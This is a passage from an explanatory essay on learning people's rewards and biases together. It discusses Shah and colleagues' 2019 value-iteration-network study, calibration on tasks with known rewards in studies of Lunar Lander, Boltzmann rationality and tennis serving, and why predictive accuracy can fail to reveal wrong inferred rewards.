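4. Train the planner and the rewards jointly, starting from there.

In the two-number model, Algorithm 1 measures m in tasks where r is known. Algorithm 2 starts from m = 1, so m + r is positive after step 3.

Algorithm 2 uses its assumption only to choose a starting point, and nothing in step 4 pulls the planner back toward optimality. In his interview with Shah, Filan pointed out that the strength of such an assumption depends on how long training runs and how large its steps are. He suggested penalizing the distance from the optimal planner's weights. Shah agreed that a penalty would be easier to control. He had used initialization because it was the first approach he thought of and it seemed to work.

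### The simulated people

The tasks were randomly generated 14×14 grids with walls. Seven squares in each grid carried a positive or negative reward. The demonstrator could stay put or move in any of four directions, and each move had some chance of slipping sideways.

The twelve demonstrators were of six kinds, each with a noiseless and a noisy version. One kind was optimal. A *naive* hyperbolic discounter headed for a large reward but gave in to a smaller one on the way, while a *sophisticated* one foresaw the temptation and took a longer, more dangerous route around it. A *myopic* demonstrator could see only nearby rewards. The last two kinds were *overconfident* and *underconfident* about whether their moves would succeed. The noiseless versions took the best action by their own estimates, even if those were distorted, and the noisy versions chose by the Boltzmann rule.

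The researchers used 8,000 policies from each demonstrator. Algorithm 1 received the true rewards for 7,000 of them and had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000, though Shah recalled in the interview that half the rewards were known. Algorithm 2 received no true rewards, but it used a further 7,000 simulated optimal policies to initialize.

For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained two more planners without using the demonstrator's behavior, fitting one VIN to optimal agents and another to Boltzmann-rational agents. They then froze both planners and inferred only the rewards. Because every method used the same kind of network, these comparisons separate the effect of learning the demonstrator's biases from the effect of planning with a network. All results are averages over ten runs.

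An inferred reward function's score was the amount of true reward collected by the best policy for it, as a percentage of the maximum. Positive and negative rewards were roughly balanced, so a random reward function should score about zero. Shah told Filan that the score depends mainly on finding the most valuable square in the grid. A method can therefore score well while getting many of the smaller rewards wrong.

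They also tested the planner and the reward function together by using them to predict the demonstrator's actions in new grids. These grids had the same rewards but different walls, so copying the old policy square by square would not have given perfect predictions.

### The most accurate predictions came with useless rewards

The table gives both measurements for the optimal demonstrator. "Random start" means training without the optimal initialization, and "alternating" means training the planner and the rewards in turn instead of at the same time.

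| Method | Actions predicted correctly in new grids | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training, random start | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Joint training, optimal start (Algorithm 2) | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Alternating training, random start | 63.0% | −4.2% |
| Alternating training, optimal start | 62.8% | 86.2% |
| Known rewards first (Algorithm 1) | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| VIN that assumes an optimal person | 61.3% | 87.3% |
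| VIN that assumes a Boltzmann-rational person | 59.8% | 73.9% |
| Exact planner that assumes an optimal person | 25.7% | 98.1% |

Joint training from a random start predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions best, by almost nine percentage points. It also predicted best for each of the other eleven demonstrators, leading Algorithm 2 by 5 to 9 points. A developer who chose among these methods by accuracy on new grids would have picked it every time and ended up with a reward function worth 2.6% of the maximum.

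The two alternating methods show the problem even more clearly. Averaged over the twelve demonstrators, they predicted actions about equally well, with 61.0% correct from a random start and 60.7% from an optimal start. But their inferred rewards scored −3.9% and 85.0% respectively, a difference of almost 90 points.

The exact planner, by contrast, had the best rewards and the worst predictions. This is weaker evidence because its 25.7% accuracy is surprisingly low for a planner built on the correct assumption that the person is optimal. Random guessing among five actions would be right 20% of the time. Shah and colleagues point out that several actions are often equally good, which makes high accuracy hard for any method, but they do not explain why the exact planner did so much worse than the networks. The comparison among the VINs does not depend on the exact planner's accuracy.

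### What went wrong in joint training?

Joint training from a random start scored 2.6%, with an uncertainty of 3.7, for all twelve demonstrators. Alternating training from a random start also gave useless rewards, but its scores varied between −8.7% and −0.8%. The twelve identical scores suggest that the rewards inferred by joint training hardly depended on whose behavior the system observed. This is an inference, because the paper does not comment on the identical scores, and a mistake in compiling the results could also explain them.

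The learned rewards were probably uninformative in every run, rather than reversed in some of them, because the uncertainty over ten runs was only 3.7 points. In the two-number model, joint training from a random start would produce a fully reversed reward function about half the time. A reversed reward function leads to the worst square in the grid and should score near −100%. A mixture of good and reversed runs would therefore average about zero, but with an uncertainty of tens of points.

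The high accuracy is harder to explain, because the network's only inputs were the map and the reward function, and the map does not show where the goals are. Each task's reward function consists of 196 adjustable numbers, one per square, and the network may have learned to use them as coded directions to follow instead of as measures of how much the person wants to be on each square. The same planner could then predict well on a grid with new walls, but the numbers would be useless to any other planner. This explanation doesn't fit well with the identical scores, because the codes for different demonstrators should have led to at least slightly different results. The published results do not settle which explanation is right.

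Whatever the mechanism, testing on new grids could not detect the failure, because it always paired the inferred reward function with the planner learned alongside it. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* reports a similar problem in systems that learn rewards from people's preferences. Researchers working on those systems had mostly judged a reward function by the policy trained alongside it, which can miss reward functions that fail when used to train a new policy from scratch. The paper recommends testing by retraining. Shah and colleagues' reward score is a test of this kind, since it gives the inferred rewards to a separate, perfect planner. But calculating the score requires the true rewards, which are available in a simulation, though not for a real person.

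Two years earlier, Steinhardt and Evans had considered the objection that a model with the right goals should eventually predict better, because it can explain details of behavior that a model with the wrong goals cannot. They thought this reasonable but gave a counterexample from language modeling, where models that treated text as a simple sequence of words had predicted better than models built on grammatical trees. They also suggested giving extra weight to the predictions most closely tied to the reward function. The 2019 study did not try this, and it would require some idea beforehand of which predictions those are.

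### Did the loss from using a network outweigh the benefit?

Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the planner can help, but that the benefit is "dwarfed" by the loss from using a network instead of an exact planner. To measure that loss, they replaced the VIN with *soft value iteration*, which uses a smooth approximation of the maximum so that gradients can pass through it. On the optimal demonstrator this exact planner scored 98.1%. They compare this with 86.9% for Algorithm 1 and 86.2% for Algorithm 2. (Their full results list the 86.2% under alternating training. Joint training, which is how they define Algorithm 2, scored 88.5%. The difference does not affect their argument.)

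Part of the loss comes from this particular network. Tamar and colleagues used more rounds on larger grids so that information about the goal could reach every square. Shah and colleagues used ten rounds on a 14×14 grid, where opposite corners are 26 moves apart even without walls. Shah told Filan he thought ten was too few for the network to represent optimal planning exactly. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) identifies another weakness of VINs, which treat every action as available in every state.

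The comparison on the optimal demonstrator also favors the exact planner, because its assumption that the person is optimal is true in this case. The group averages below come from the study's full results, which include the same planner's scores on all the other demonstrators.

| Method | Six noiseless demonstrators | Six noisy demonstrators | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact planner that assumes an optimal person | 96% | 48% | 71.9% |
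| VIN that assumes an optimal person | 87% | 47% | 67.0% |
| VIN that assumes a Boltzmann-rational person | 75% | 85% | 79.7% |
| Algorithm 1 | 87% | 92% | 89.5% |
| Algorithm 2 | 87% | 86% | 86.4% |

The paper's conclusion holds for the noiseless demonstrators. The exact planner leads by 9 points, even though five of the six demonstrators are biased, and learning the planner does no better than using a VIN that assumes optimality. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality works here because the demonstrator usually reaches the best square eventually, and knowing that square's location is enough for a nearly optimal plan.

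The exact planner does badly on the noisy demonstrators, although it still scores 92.1% for the noisy underconfident one. It scores only 8.7% for the demonstrator whose sole flaw is noise. A planner that assumes optimality must attribute every random slip to the rewards. Across all twelve demonstrators, using a VIN instead of an exact planner under this assumption lowers the average score by 4.9 points. Learning the planner instead of assuming optimality raises it by 19 points with Algorithm 2 and 22 with Algorithm 1, about four times the loss from using a VIN.

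But that comparison overstates the advantage of learning, because nobody who expected noise would assume optimality. The natural alternative is an exact planner that assumes Boltzmann rationality, which the study does not report. The VIN that makes this assumption averages 85% on the noisy demonstrators, only a point behind Algorithm 2. If exact planning added 9 points, as it did on the noiseless demonstrators, the exact planner would reach about 94% and beat both algorithms. Shah also expected that someone willing to assume Boltzmann rationality could skip the network and do better.

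The word "dwarfed" is therefore fair, but only if the observer already knows roughly how noisy people are. An observer who does not know this might choose the wrong fixed assumption. The learning algorithms usually did about as well as the better of the two VINs with fixed assumptions, and nobody had to say in advance which was better.

### Did the network learn biases or just noise?

Without its final step of joint training, Algorithm 2 is the same as the VIN that assumes an optimal person. That step raised the average score from 67.0% to 86.4%, but almost all of the improvement came from the noisy demonstrators. On the noiseless demonstrators, most of which had a systematic bias, the average stayed at 87%. This suggests that the network mainly learned how noisy each demonstrator was during joint training.

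The results for the noisy hyperbolic discounters support this reading. Algorithm 2 scored 75.8% on the naive discounter and 77.0% on the sophisticated one. The VIN that assumed Boltzmann rationality, with no representation of temptation, scored 77.3% and 74.5%, while Algorithm 1 scored 98.5% and 98.8%. Algorithm 1's scores are the study's best evidence that a network can learn a systematic bias and correct for it, but they depended on knowing 7,000 true reward functions. On the noisy overconfident demonstrator, however, Algorithm 1 scored only 79.2%, while the VIN that assumed Boltzmann rationality scored 84.1%.

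Shah was surprised that knowing the rewards did not help more overall. He and his colleagues suggest that Algorithm 2 benefits from initially assuming that demonstrators are close to optimal, which was a good assumption for most of those they tested. Algorithm 1 did not start with this assumption.

### How far do the results generalize?

All the demonstrators were simulated, and each of the five biases was a small modification of value iteration, the algorithm that a VIN imitates. People who plan in an entirely different way would be harder for the network to learn. The study tested only one architecture. The algorithms also received complete policies, meaning what the demonstrator would do on every square of every grid. Shah and colleagues say the algorithms could easily use recorded paths instead, but they did not test this.

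Filan pointed out that many human biases are false beliefs about the world, whereas the study gave the network an accurate world model. Shah replied that a planner can represent a false belief by distorting the world model before it plans. But the VIN learned only one distorted version of how moves work and applied it in every grid. This version can represent a person who always overestimates the risk of slipping, but not someone who is wrong about one cafe's opening hours.

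These limits weaken the positive results much more than the negative one. Predictive accuracy failed as a test of the inferred rewards even under favorable conditions, with simple tasks, complete policies and thousands of examples per person. Real data would make rewards harder to infer, and there is no obvious reason it would make predictive accuracy a better test of them.

Shah himself became less optimistic about the approach. In a short summary of the paper on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, he wrote that he no longer had much hope for inferring a complete account of human values that an AI could then optimize (announced by the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in *Rohin Publishes “Learning Biases and Rewards Simultaneously”*, 2019). He expected hand-written models of specific biases to work better in the near term. He still thought the impossibility theorem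 would be a problem only in theory, but he did not expect this method to be the way around it.

In the 2020 AXRP interview, Shah told Filan that he was "not at all convinced" the paper would matter for aligning advanced AI. By then he mostly agreed with a defense of Boltzmann rationality that Filan put to him, which was that a model of a person has to give every action a reasonable probability and better actions a higher one, and the Boltzmann rule does both. Shah imagined a future AI assistant that learned what people want by asking questions, reading, and checking its plans with them. It would get much less than a fifth of its information from watching them act.

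The results support his optimism about the theorem only where people are close to optimal. A rough assumption of near-optimality was enough to avoid useless rewards, but the demonstrators were designed to be close to optimal. If real people are far from optimal in some area of life, initializing the model with that assumption could lead to wrong rewards, and accurate predictions would not reveal the error.

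### Later models of suboptimal behavior

Some later models give the planner less freedom than a neural network has. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant β in the Boltzmann formula with a function β(s), so that a person can be reliable in some states and erratic in others. As long as β(s) stays positive, the best action is the most probable one, so this model cannot turn a preference into its opposite in a single choice. It can still absorb the strength of a preference. For example, someone who takes cake at lunch 73% of the time could have a reward difference of 1 and a β of 1, or a reward difference of 0.1 and a β of 10.

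Laidlaw and Dragan instead model a person as a probability distribution over whole policies and update it as they watch the person act. If a simulated commuter keeps taking route A, the model assigns a higher probability to route A in the future. The model matched models that imitate human data at predicting people's behavior and collaborating with them, while using far less of that data. Prediction and collaboration are useful, but given the 2019 results, success at them is not evidence that a model has separated a person's goals from their biases.

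Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite this model, along with earlier attempts to learn how people are suboptimal, as ways to improve reward inference. They note that all of this work assumes a person's policy stays fixed over time. In their film example, a planner fitted to the user's early choices could mistake some of the user's sampling of films for a lasting bias.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) avoids modeling the planner. The analyst declares how far each demonstrator may fall short of the best possible result, and the method finds all the reward functions consistent with that limit. In the cake example, suppose the analyst declares that the person loses at most 0.5 per meal by choosing badly. If the person prefers cake, they lose 0.27 times the reward difference, because they take salad 27% of the time, so the difference can be at most about 1.85.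 If they prefer salad, they lose 0.73 times the difference, which can then be at most about 0.68. Both preferences remain possible, so the analyst can see that the data do not determine which one the person has.

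## Does calibrating the planner on tasks with known rewards solve the problem?

In calibration, as in Shah and colleagues' Algorithm 1, the observer first fits the planner on tasks with known rewards, so only the planner has to be learned. This avoids the limit in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because the known rewards give the observer information about the person's goals that behavior could not.

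### How calibration breaks the tie

In the cake example, the person takes cake at 73% of meals, so the reward difference and the bias must sum to 1.0. Suppose the same person also chooses between two identical pots of yogurt, one at eye level and one on a lower shelf. Because the pots are identical, the reward difference should be 0. If the person takes the pot at eye level 62% of the time, the log-odds are 0.5, and all of that must be bias. If the cake is also at eye level and the bias is the same there, the reward difference between cake and salad is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. The person still prefers cake, but only half as much as we would infer if we assumed no bias.

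Calibration only works if the bias is the same in both tasks. Cake may tempt people in a way that plain yogurt doesn't. The table shows what happens if the observer wrongly assumes a bias of 0.5 at lunch.

| True bias at lunch | True reward difference | Inferred reward difference | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The error in the inferred reward equals the change in bias. In the last row, the observer would serve cake to someone who prefers salad. The predictions are the same in all three rows, 62% for the yogurt and 73% for the cake, so the observer can't detect the error from either set of choices.

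The assumption about the yogurt can also fail. Suppose the person dislikes bending down, and 0.3 of the pull toward the higher pot is a wish to save effort. That wish is a goal, but the observer has assumed a reward difference of 0 and so counts it as bias. If the salad is on the lower shelf too, the person's full reward difference at lunch is 0.8, and the observer infers 0.5. Putting the two errors together gives

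error in inferred reward = (bias at lunch − bias with yogurt) − (true reward with yogurt − assumed reward with yogurt)

Calibration does not eliminate absorption. If the person wants something in the calibration task that the observer has left out of the reward function, the planner absorbs that preference, and the observer then discounts it as bias in every later task.

A single known reward is also not enough when β, the reliability of the person's choices, is unknown. The log-odds are then β times the reward difference, plus the bias. If the observer sees only one choice, and the person takes an option known to be better by 1 73% of the time, the data fit a β of 1 with no bias, but also a β of 0 with a bias of 1, which describes someone who ignores rewards. The observer can distinguish the two by changing the reward. For example, if the observer pays 20 cents for taking the pot at eye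 level and its share rises from 62% to 82%, the log-odds rise from 0.5 to 1.5, so 20 cents is worth 1.0 and the preference for cake is worth about 10 cents.

A third choice lets the observer check the model of the planner. With the 20 cents on the lower pot instead, the log-odds of choosing the higher pot should be −0.5, so the person should take it 38% of the time. If the person actually takes it half the time, the observer can now see that the model is wrong.

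### Learning what people believe about a game

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, calibrated a planner with a different kind of bias. They assumed that people plan sensibly but are wrong about the *dynamics*, or how actions change the state of the world. For example, a driver who brakes too late on an icy road may be braking at the right time for a dry one.

The observer sees the driver's actions but not the outcomes that the driver expected. If the observer knows where the driver wants to go, though, those expectations leave traces in the choices. Reddy and colleagues write the value of an action in task i as

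Qᵢ(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γ Vᵢ(s′)]

where Rᵢ is the known reward function, and T is the dynamics that the person believes in. Every task has its own R and Q, but all of them share one T. The person chooses by the Boltzmann rule, and the algorithm looks for the T that makes the observed actions most probable.

One task is not enough here either, because if a player only ever heads for one target, the fitted belief could be that any key leads straight to it. Adding targets rules this out, since the same T must then fit the different keys the player presses for different targets. In a simulated 7×7 grid with 49 possible targets, Reddy and colleagues gave the user scrambled arrow keys, and the learned beliefs became more accurate as the number of training targets grew. The beliefs were much easier to learn when the scrambling was the same everywhere than when it varied from square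 to square.

Reddy and colleagues also compared calibration with other ways of inferring rewards. Standard IRL failed when it assumed that the simulated user knew what the keys did, but it recovered accurate rewards when given the calibrated beliefs. An algorithm that learned the rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than calibration. Reddy and colleagues add in a footnote that their algorithm could in principle run without known rewards, but that this usually makes the correct beliefs too hard to learn.

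Their study with real people used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad between two flags. Twelve people played it, and each of the nine possible landing sites was a separate task. The researchers took the reward function from the game: a large bonus for landing between the flags, a large penalty for crashing or flying off, and smaller penalties for speed, tilt and moving away from the site. From 45 landing attempts per person, the algorithm inferred that people played as though the game ran more slowly than it did.

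The researchers then used this result to build an assistant. For each key press, it worked out where the player would have expected to be next in the slower game, then carried out the real action that would bring them closest to that state. With the assistant, players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less (p < 0.0001 for both). Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

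This is good evidence that calibration can find a bias in real people that is useful to correct. But the assistant inferred only the players' moment-to-moment intentions. Nobody tried to infer a human player's reward function in a new task, so the only evidence on that comes from the simulated users.

The bias may also not have been a false belief about the game's dynamics. Unassisted players performed only 18 actions a minute, compared with 84 when assisted, and someone who reacts too slowly may look a lot like someone who expects the game to be slower. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people might know the true dynamics but lack the capacity to plan with them. The distinction hardly matters in Lunar Lander, since the assistant helps either way. But if players had a minute to think about each move, a false belief would still harm their play, while slow reactions would not.

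### Learning how reliable people are

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, calibrated only the β in the Boltzmann rule. A person's β should be lower when steering a character through a maze under time pressure than when saying which of two finished routes is better, because steering is harder. Yet researchers often set β to 1 for every kind of data.

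Seven people took part in their user study. Each saw a 10×10 grid of colored tiles and a list of how many points each color was worth, and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five such lists. The researchers made the demonstrations hard on purpose by running the game at six steps a second and having the character keep sliding if the player pressed nothing. To test each list, they estimated β from the other four and then inferred that list's point values from the person's behavior.

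For demonstrations, the calibrated β gave better rewards than the default of 1 (p = 0.02). For comparisons it made no significant difference (p = 0.34), since people answered those almost perfectly. The clearest gain (p = 0.0001) came when the system could choose which kind of question to ask. If calibration shows that someone's demonstrations are unreliable, the system can ask for comparisons instead. These results cover 35 trials, but each person contributed five, and trials from the same person are not independent, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence.

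A single β can also help with systematic biases, even though it can't represent them. When Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were both short-sighted and overly focused on the most intense moments, the default β gave a regret of 0.37, on a scale where 0 is as good as knowing the true rewards and 1 is no better than acting at random. The calibrated β reduced this to 0.11, and a perfect model of both biases gave 0.05. In effect, calibration made the system treat the person's choices as weaker evidence of their rewards.

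They advise an observer who can't calibrate to guess a low β. When a person makes a choice worth 2 less than the best one, the true reward function gives that choice a probability of at most 13.5% if the observer assumes a β of 1. If the observer assumes a β of 5, the limit is 0.005%, so a single such mistake practically rules out the true reward function.

### What professional tennis players believe about their serves

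Researchers don't have to assign a reward function if people already have an obvious one. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) assume that professional tennis players want to win. One player serves throughout each *service game*, and the first player with at least four points and a lead of two wins it. Winning the game counts as 1 and losing it as 0. The paper studies whether the server chooses to aim to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body.

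A server who always chose the same direction would be easy to anticipate, so good players mix. The theory predicts that if both players mix optimally, every direction gives the server the same chance of winning the game, because otherwise the server could gain by using the better direction more often. Anderson and colleagues estimated these chances from point-by-point records, allowing the chances to vary with the score and with the directions of the last two first serves. They then calculated the best serve in every situation.

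The serve directions were not equally effective. Rafael Nadal won 71% of his service games against Novak Djokovic, and they estimate that the best strategy would have won about 92%. They estimate that it would have raised Djokovic's rate against Nadal from 83% to 94%. They rejected the hypothesis that serving was optimal in all 99 combinations of server, receiver and court surface that they tested. Small errors add up quickly under tennis scoring, because raising the server's chance of winning each point from 50% to 55% raises the chance of winning the game from 50% to 62.3%.

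With the goal fixed, Anderson and colleagues could ask what kind of mistake this was. The servers might have planned badly, for example by thinking only about the current point, or planned well with wrong beliefs about which serves work. Andy Murray won about 72% of the games he served to Djokovic. With correct beliefs, a server who looked no further than the current point would have won 86%, and one who planned the whole game would have won 87%. Short-sightedness alone would have lowered his win rate by only one percentage point, so they conclude that the main problem was wrong beliefs.

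They also inferred the beliefs that would make the actual serves optimal. If Murray was planning the whole game, his serves were optimal only if he expected to win 58% of the time, which is far too pessimistic. For most pairs of players, a model with a shorter planning horizon and less distorted beliefs fit better.

The size of the gains is doubtful for two reasons. First, receivers would notice a server who always picked the best direction, and would adapt. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this and advise players against the strategy, although they find smaller gains from mixed strategies that are harder to detect. Second, the option with the highest noisy estimate tends to be overestimated. Anderson and colleagues tested for this by scoring their strategy on 500 random variations of the estimates, but those variations are centered on the same estimates used to build the strategy, so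 they can't remove all of the exaggeration. Choosing the strategy on half of the matches and scoring it on the other half would be a cleaner test.

Other researchers doubt that there is a mistake to explain. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) analyzed nearly 500,000 serves from 3,000 matches and found win rates consistent with optimal mixing. They tested individual points, while Anderson and colleagues tested whole service games, where small advantages add up and are easier to detect.

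### Does the person want the reward on offer?

All three studies assume that people wanted what the researchers said they wanted. Ghosal and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour, with a minimum of $15 in total, and mention no bonus for scoring well. By the twenty-fifth demonstration, a participant might care more about finishing than about the color of the tiles. Calibration would record this as a low β. If the observer then used that β to interpret decisions the person did care about, it would discount them too heavily. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes they can "incept" a reward function into a person's head.

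The Lunar Lander players rated their understanding of how to complete the task at 6.42 out of 7 on average, but their enjoyment of the unassisted game at only 3.92. The first rating shows that they knew what the researchers wanted, but not how much they wanted it themselves or whether some preferred a spectacular crash to a slow landing.

The obvious remedy is to study people with a lot at stake. Professional tennis looks ideal from this point of view, with large prizes and years of practice, yet even there the reward is open to dispute. Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, uses the same database of matches to study how much risk servers take. A risky serve wins more points outright but misses more often. Earlier work by Klaassen and Magnus (2009) had found that players don't balance these perfectly, and treated the difference as inefficiency. Dupuy instead assumes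 that players optimize perfectly, and that they like winning a long rally more than winning with a serve that never comes back. In this model a server maximizes

chance of winning the point + w × chance of winning it in a rally

where w is the extra weight on rallies. The estimated w is positive for 119 of 151 players, and significantly so for 76 of them. It is significantly negative for only three.

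Dupuy estimates that players who dropped this preference would raise the share of points they win on their serve by 0.4 percentage points. That would raise their chance of winning a match by 2.4 percentage points, which would have been worth about $33,000 in expected prize money at the 2025 US Open. An observer who takes winning as the known reward would call the preference a mistake. In Dupuy's model, players give up that money to enjoy their work, so a coach who corrected the preference would make them worse off.

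Dupuy's evidence that players enjoy rallies is suggestive at best. He cites psychological research on absorption in challenging activities, players' statements that they want to enjoy themselves, and top players' practice habits. They spend about 90% of their practice time on rallies, even though servers win about 45% of their points with unreturned serves. But players might practice rallies because rallies are harder to learn, and they might serve cautiously because they dread the embarrassment of a double fault or misjudge the odds. The match data can't distinguish these explanations, because Dupuy gets w by assuming players make no mistakes, just as Anderson and colleagues get false beliefs by assuming players have no goals besides winning. Both papers could be right, since one is about risk and the other about direction.

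The best reply is that an observer can vary the stakes. If players serve cautiously because they like rallies, a larger prize should make them less cautious, because winning now counts for more relative to enjoyment. If they are simply wrong about which serve works best, the size of the prize shouldn't matter. The observer can also show players their own statistics, which should change how misinformed players serve but not how players who like rallies serve. Neither test is perfect. Bigger prizes also make players more nervous, for instance, which may change how they serve. But experiments like these can catch a wrong assumption about the reward that observing more matches of the same kind can't reveal.

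High stakes also limit the effect of other goals. Even if Dupuy is entirely right, the players lose only 0.4 more points in every hundred they serve because of their other goal. A bored volunteer paid by the hour has no comparable reason to keep boredom from affecting their choices.

### Does a bias measured in one task apply in another?

Ghosal and colleagues used simulated people to test how well β carries over between reward functions. For short-sighted people, the best-fitting β stayed nearly the same whatever the rewards were. For people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes, it varied much more, so a β measured under one reward function could be badly wrong under another. Optimism distorts choices in proportion to how good the possible outcomes are, which depends on the reward function, so it does not make a person uniformly unreliable.

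A stable β did not guarantee accurate reward inference either. For extremely short-sighted people, β barely changed between reward functions and the Boltzmann rule fit their behavior almost perfectly, but the rewards inferred with it were worse than those inferred with the true model of the bias. Such people act so similarly under different goals that many reward functions explain their behavior about equally well. Even if calibration gives the observer the right planner, the behavior may contain too little information to infer the reward.

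A person's biases can also depend on how they express a preference. Someone who misjudges how a vehicle handles will steer it badly, but may easily judge which of two completed trips was better, because they can see both outcomes. A planner calibrated on one kind of feedback may therefore be wrong for the other.

Biases can also differ between people. In Lunar Lander, the researchers trained each player's assistant on data from earlier players, and when they later fitted a model to that player alone, they got the same model. That is encouraging, but they were mostly fitting a single quantity, the speed of the game, to people with a few minutes of practice. Among tennis players, the errors varied. The estimated gain from optimal serving averaged 15% for the most elite pairs and 26% over all 99 combinations, and the least successful servers had the most to gain.

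The best reply to all of this is that the observer can test transfer by using more than one kind of task with known rewards. The observer calibrates on the yogurt, applies the planner to a second task, such as choosing between bus routes for a fixed payment, and compares the inferred rewards with the true ones. Ghosal and colleagues ran a version of this test by leaving out one list of point values at a time. But all five lists belonged to the same game, so their result supports transfer to new rewards in a familiar setting and provides little evidence about transfer to a new setting. They also cite Schrum and colleagues (2022), who found that calibrating to individual people worked well in a driving simulator.

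Calibration can never test the planner on the tasks where observers want to infer rewards, because they don't know the rewards in those tasks. These tasks also tend to differ from the calibration tasks in ways that matter for bias. It is much easier to say what someone wants in a landing game than what they want from a career. A career decision involves decades of delay, other people's expectations and no chance to practice, none of which apply to a landing game. Calibration is therefore best justified when the target task closely resembles the calibration tasks, such as when someone will use the same robot arm tomorrow to pick up a different object.

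### Who decides what counts as a mistake?

Suppose a person can have $40 for certain or a 50% chance of $100, and takes the $40. If the observer takes the known reward to be dollars, the gamble is worth $50 on average, so the person has made a mistake and the fitted planner will have a bias toward safe options. If the observer thinks that each extra dollar matters less than the one before, and uses the square root of the amount as the reward instead, the certain $40 is worth 6.3 and the gamble is worth 5, so the person has chosen correctly and there is no bias to learn.

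An assistant managing the person's savings would move money into riskier investments under the first reading, to correct for the supposed bias, but not under the second. The calibration data don't show which reading is right, because the observer had to choose one before the task could count as having a known reward. That choice is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, and with calibration the observer makes it at an earlier stage.

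One answer is to use tasks in which the disputed trait makes no difference. If there are only two outcomes, winning and losing, a person's expected value is

p × value of winning + (1 − p) × value of losing

and this rises with p however cautious the person is. A player who prefers winning to losing should simply maximize the chance of winning, so no attitude to risk can excuse a serve that lowers it. This is a real strength of the tennis study. Chess, which Rawat and Rust give as an example of a task with a known reward, is slightly less clean. They score a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, but a player who settles for a draw may be timid or may value a draw at more than 0. Identical goods, such as the two pots of yogurt, work in a similar way to the two-outcome games, as does a choice between two gambles where one pays more whatever happens.

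However, the observer can't learn anything from such tasks about the trait they avoid. No number of two-outcome games will show whether to treat caution about savings as a bias, so someone has to decide that or ask the person.

Calibration at least requires a researcher to write down a reward function, which other people can read and object to. Dupuy, for example, disagrees with the assumption that tennis players only want to win, and he can point to it, offer another and work out what the alternative implies in dollars. Even if the disagreement stays unresolved, this is a considerable improvement over joint training, in which no one decides how much of a person's caution counts as a goal.

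### What should a calibration set contain?

The rewards should vary widely, and some tasks should reverse them. If some tasks pay for the higher pot and others pay for the lower one, a planner that ignores rewards can't fit the behavior, and the observer has more measurements than unknowns. Flexible planners need many more such tasks than simple planners do. Reddy and colleagues used at most seven parameters for beliefs in their continuous tasks, and warned that using more would require better ways of constraining them.

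The tasks also need to provoke the biases that matter. Choosing between identical yogurts won't show how someone handles temptation. A task that might show this is to ask the person in the morning what they want to have eaten by the evening, leave cake on the table all day, and pay them for keeping to their plan. But this makes the reward less certain, since the person may change their mind for good reasons. The observer keeps facing this trade-off because the situations that bring out strong biases are often those in which people's goals are least clear.

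Some of the tasks should use the two-outcome payoffs or identical goods described above, so that at least part of the set doesn't depend on a judgment about risk. The stakes should also range from trivial to substantial, to expose effort, boredom and enjoyment that the official reward function leaves out. If the fitted bias shrinks as the stakes rise, the observer should suspect that some of what was fitted as bias was actually a goal.

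The observer should hold out whole families of tasks from calibration, not just a few choices from each family. If a planner calibrated on shopping and driving recovers the known rewards in a card game, there is some reason to trust it on tasks a little outside those it was calibrated on. Otherwise, the observer discovers the failure before relying on the planner in a task where nobody knows the right answer.

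## Does sharing one planner across many tasks solve the problem?

Sharing one planner across tasks doesn't require knowing any of the rewards in advance. The observer watches one person in many tasks and infers a separate reward function for each task, but a single planner that must account for all of the behavior. Shah and colleagues argue that degenerate decompositions arise partly because an unrestricted planner can do something completely different in each environment, and that requiring the same procedure in similar environments rules out some of these decompositions.

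### What sharing rules out

Suppose a runner eats in the same canteen every day. She chooses cake over salad 73% of the time on ordinary days (log-odds of 1) and 27% of the time on days before a race (log-odds of −1). The canteen is the same on both kinds of day, so a planner that ignores rewards has to predict the same share for both. Its best prediction is 50%, which is wrong for both. So the indifferent decomposition, which can fit any single policy perfectly, can't fit these two together.

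This works only because the world model repeats. If the canteen moved its counters before each race, a planner could use the layout to tell the days apart and return a memorized policy for each. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a planner that can be any function can still assign any policy to any combination of world model and reward. They relied on regularization to keep their planner simple.

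### Relabeling the rewards

A planner that has to use its reward input can still misread it. Let D be the true planner and rᵢ the true reward function in task i. Let f be any invertible function that turns one reward function into another, so that f⁻¹ turns it back. Now define a new planner

D′(w, r) = D(w, f⁻¹(r))

and give each task the reward function f(rᵢ). The new planner's policy in task i is

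D′(wᵢ, f(rᵢ)) = D(wᵢ, f⁻¹(f(rᵢ))) = D(wᵢ, rᵢ) = πᵢ

The relabeled pair fits any number of tasks exactly as well as the true pair does. It also predicts what the person will do when an old reward function is combined with a new world model, so the 2019 study's test on grids with new walls could not distinguish the two pairs.

The table applies this to the runner.

| Planner | Inferred reward difference, ordinary day | Inferred reward difference, before a race | Predicted shares of cake |
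|---|---|---|---|
| True: log-odds = reward | 1 | −1 | 73%, 27% |
| Ignores the reward | Anything | Anything | 50%, 50% |
| Flipped: log-odds = −reward | −1 | 1 | 73%, 27% |
| Shifted: log-odds = reward + 1 | 0 | −2 | 73%, 27% |

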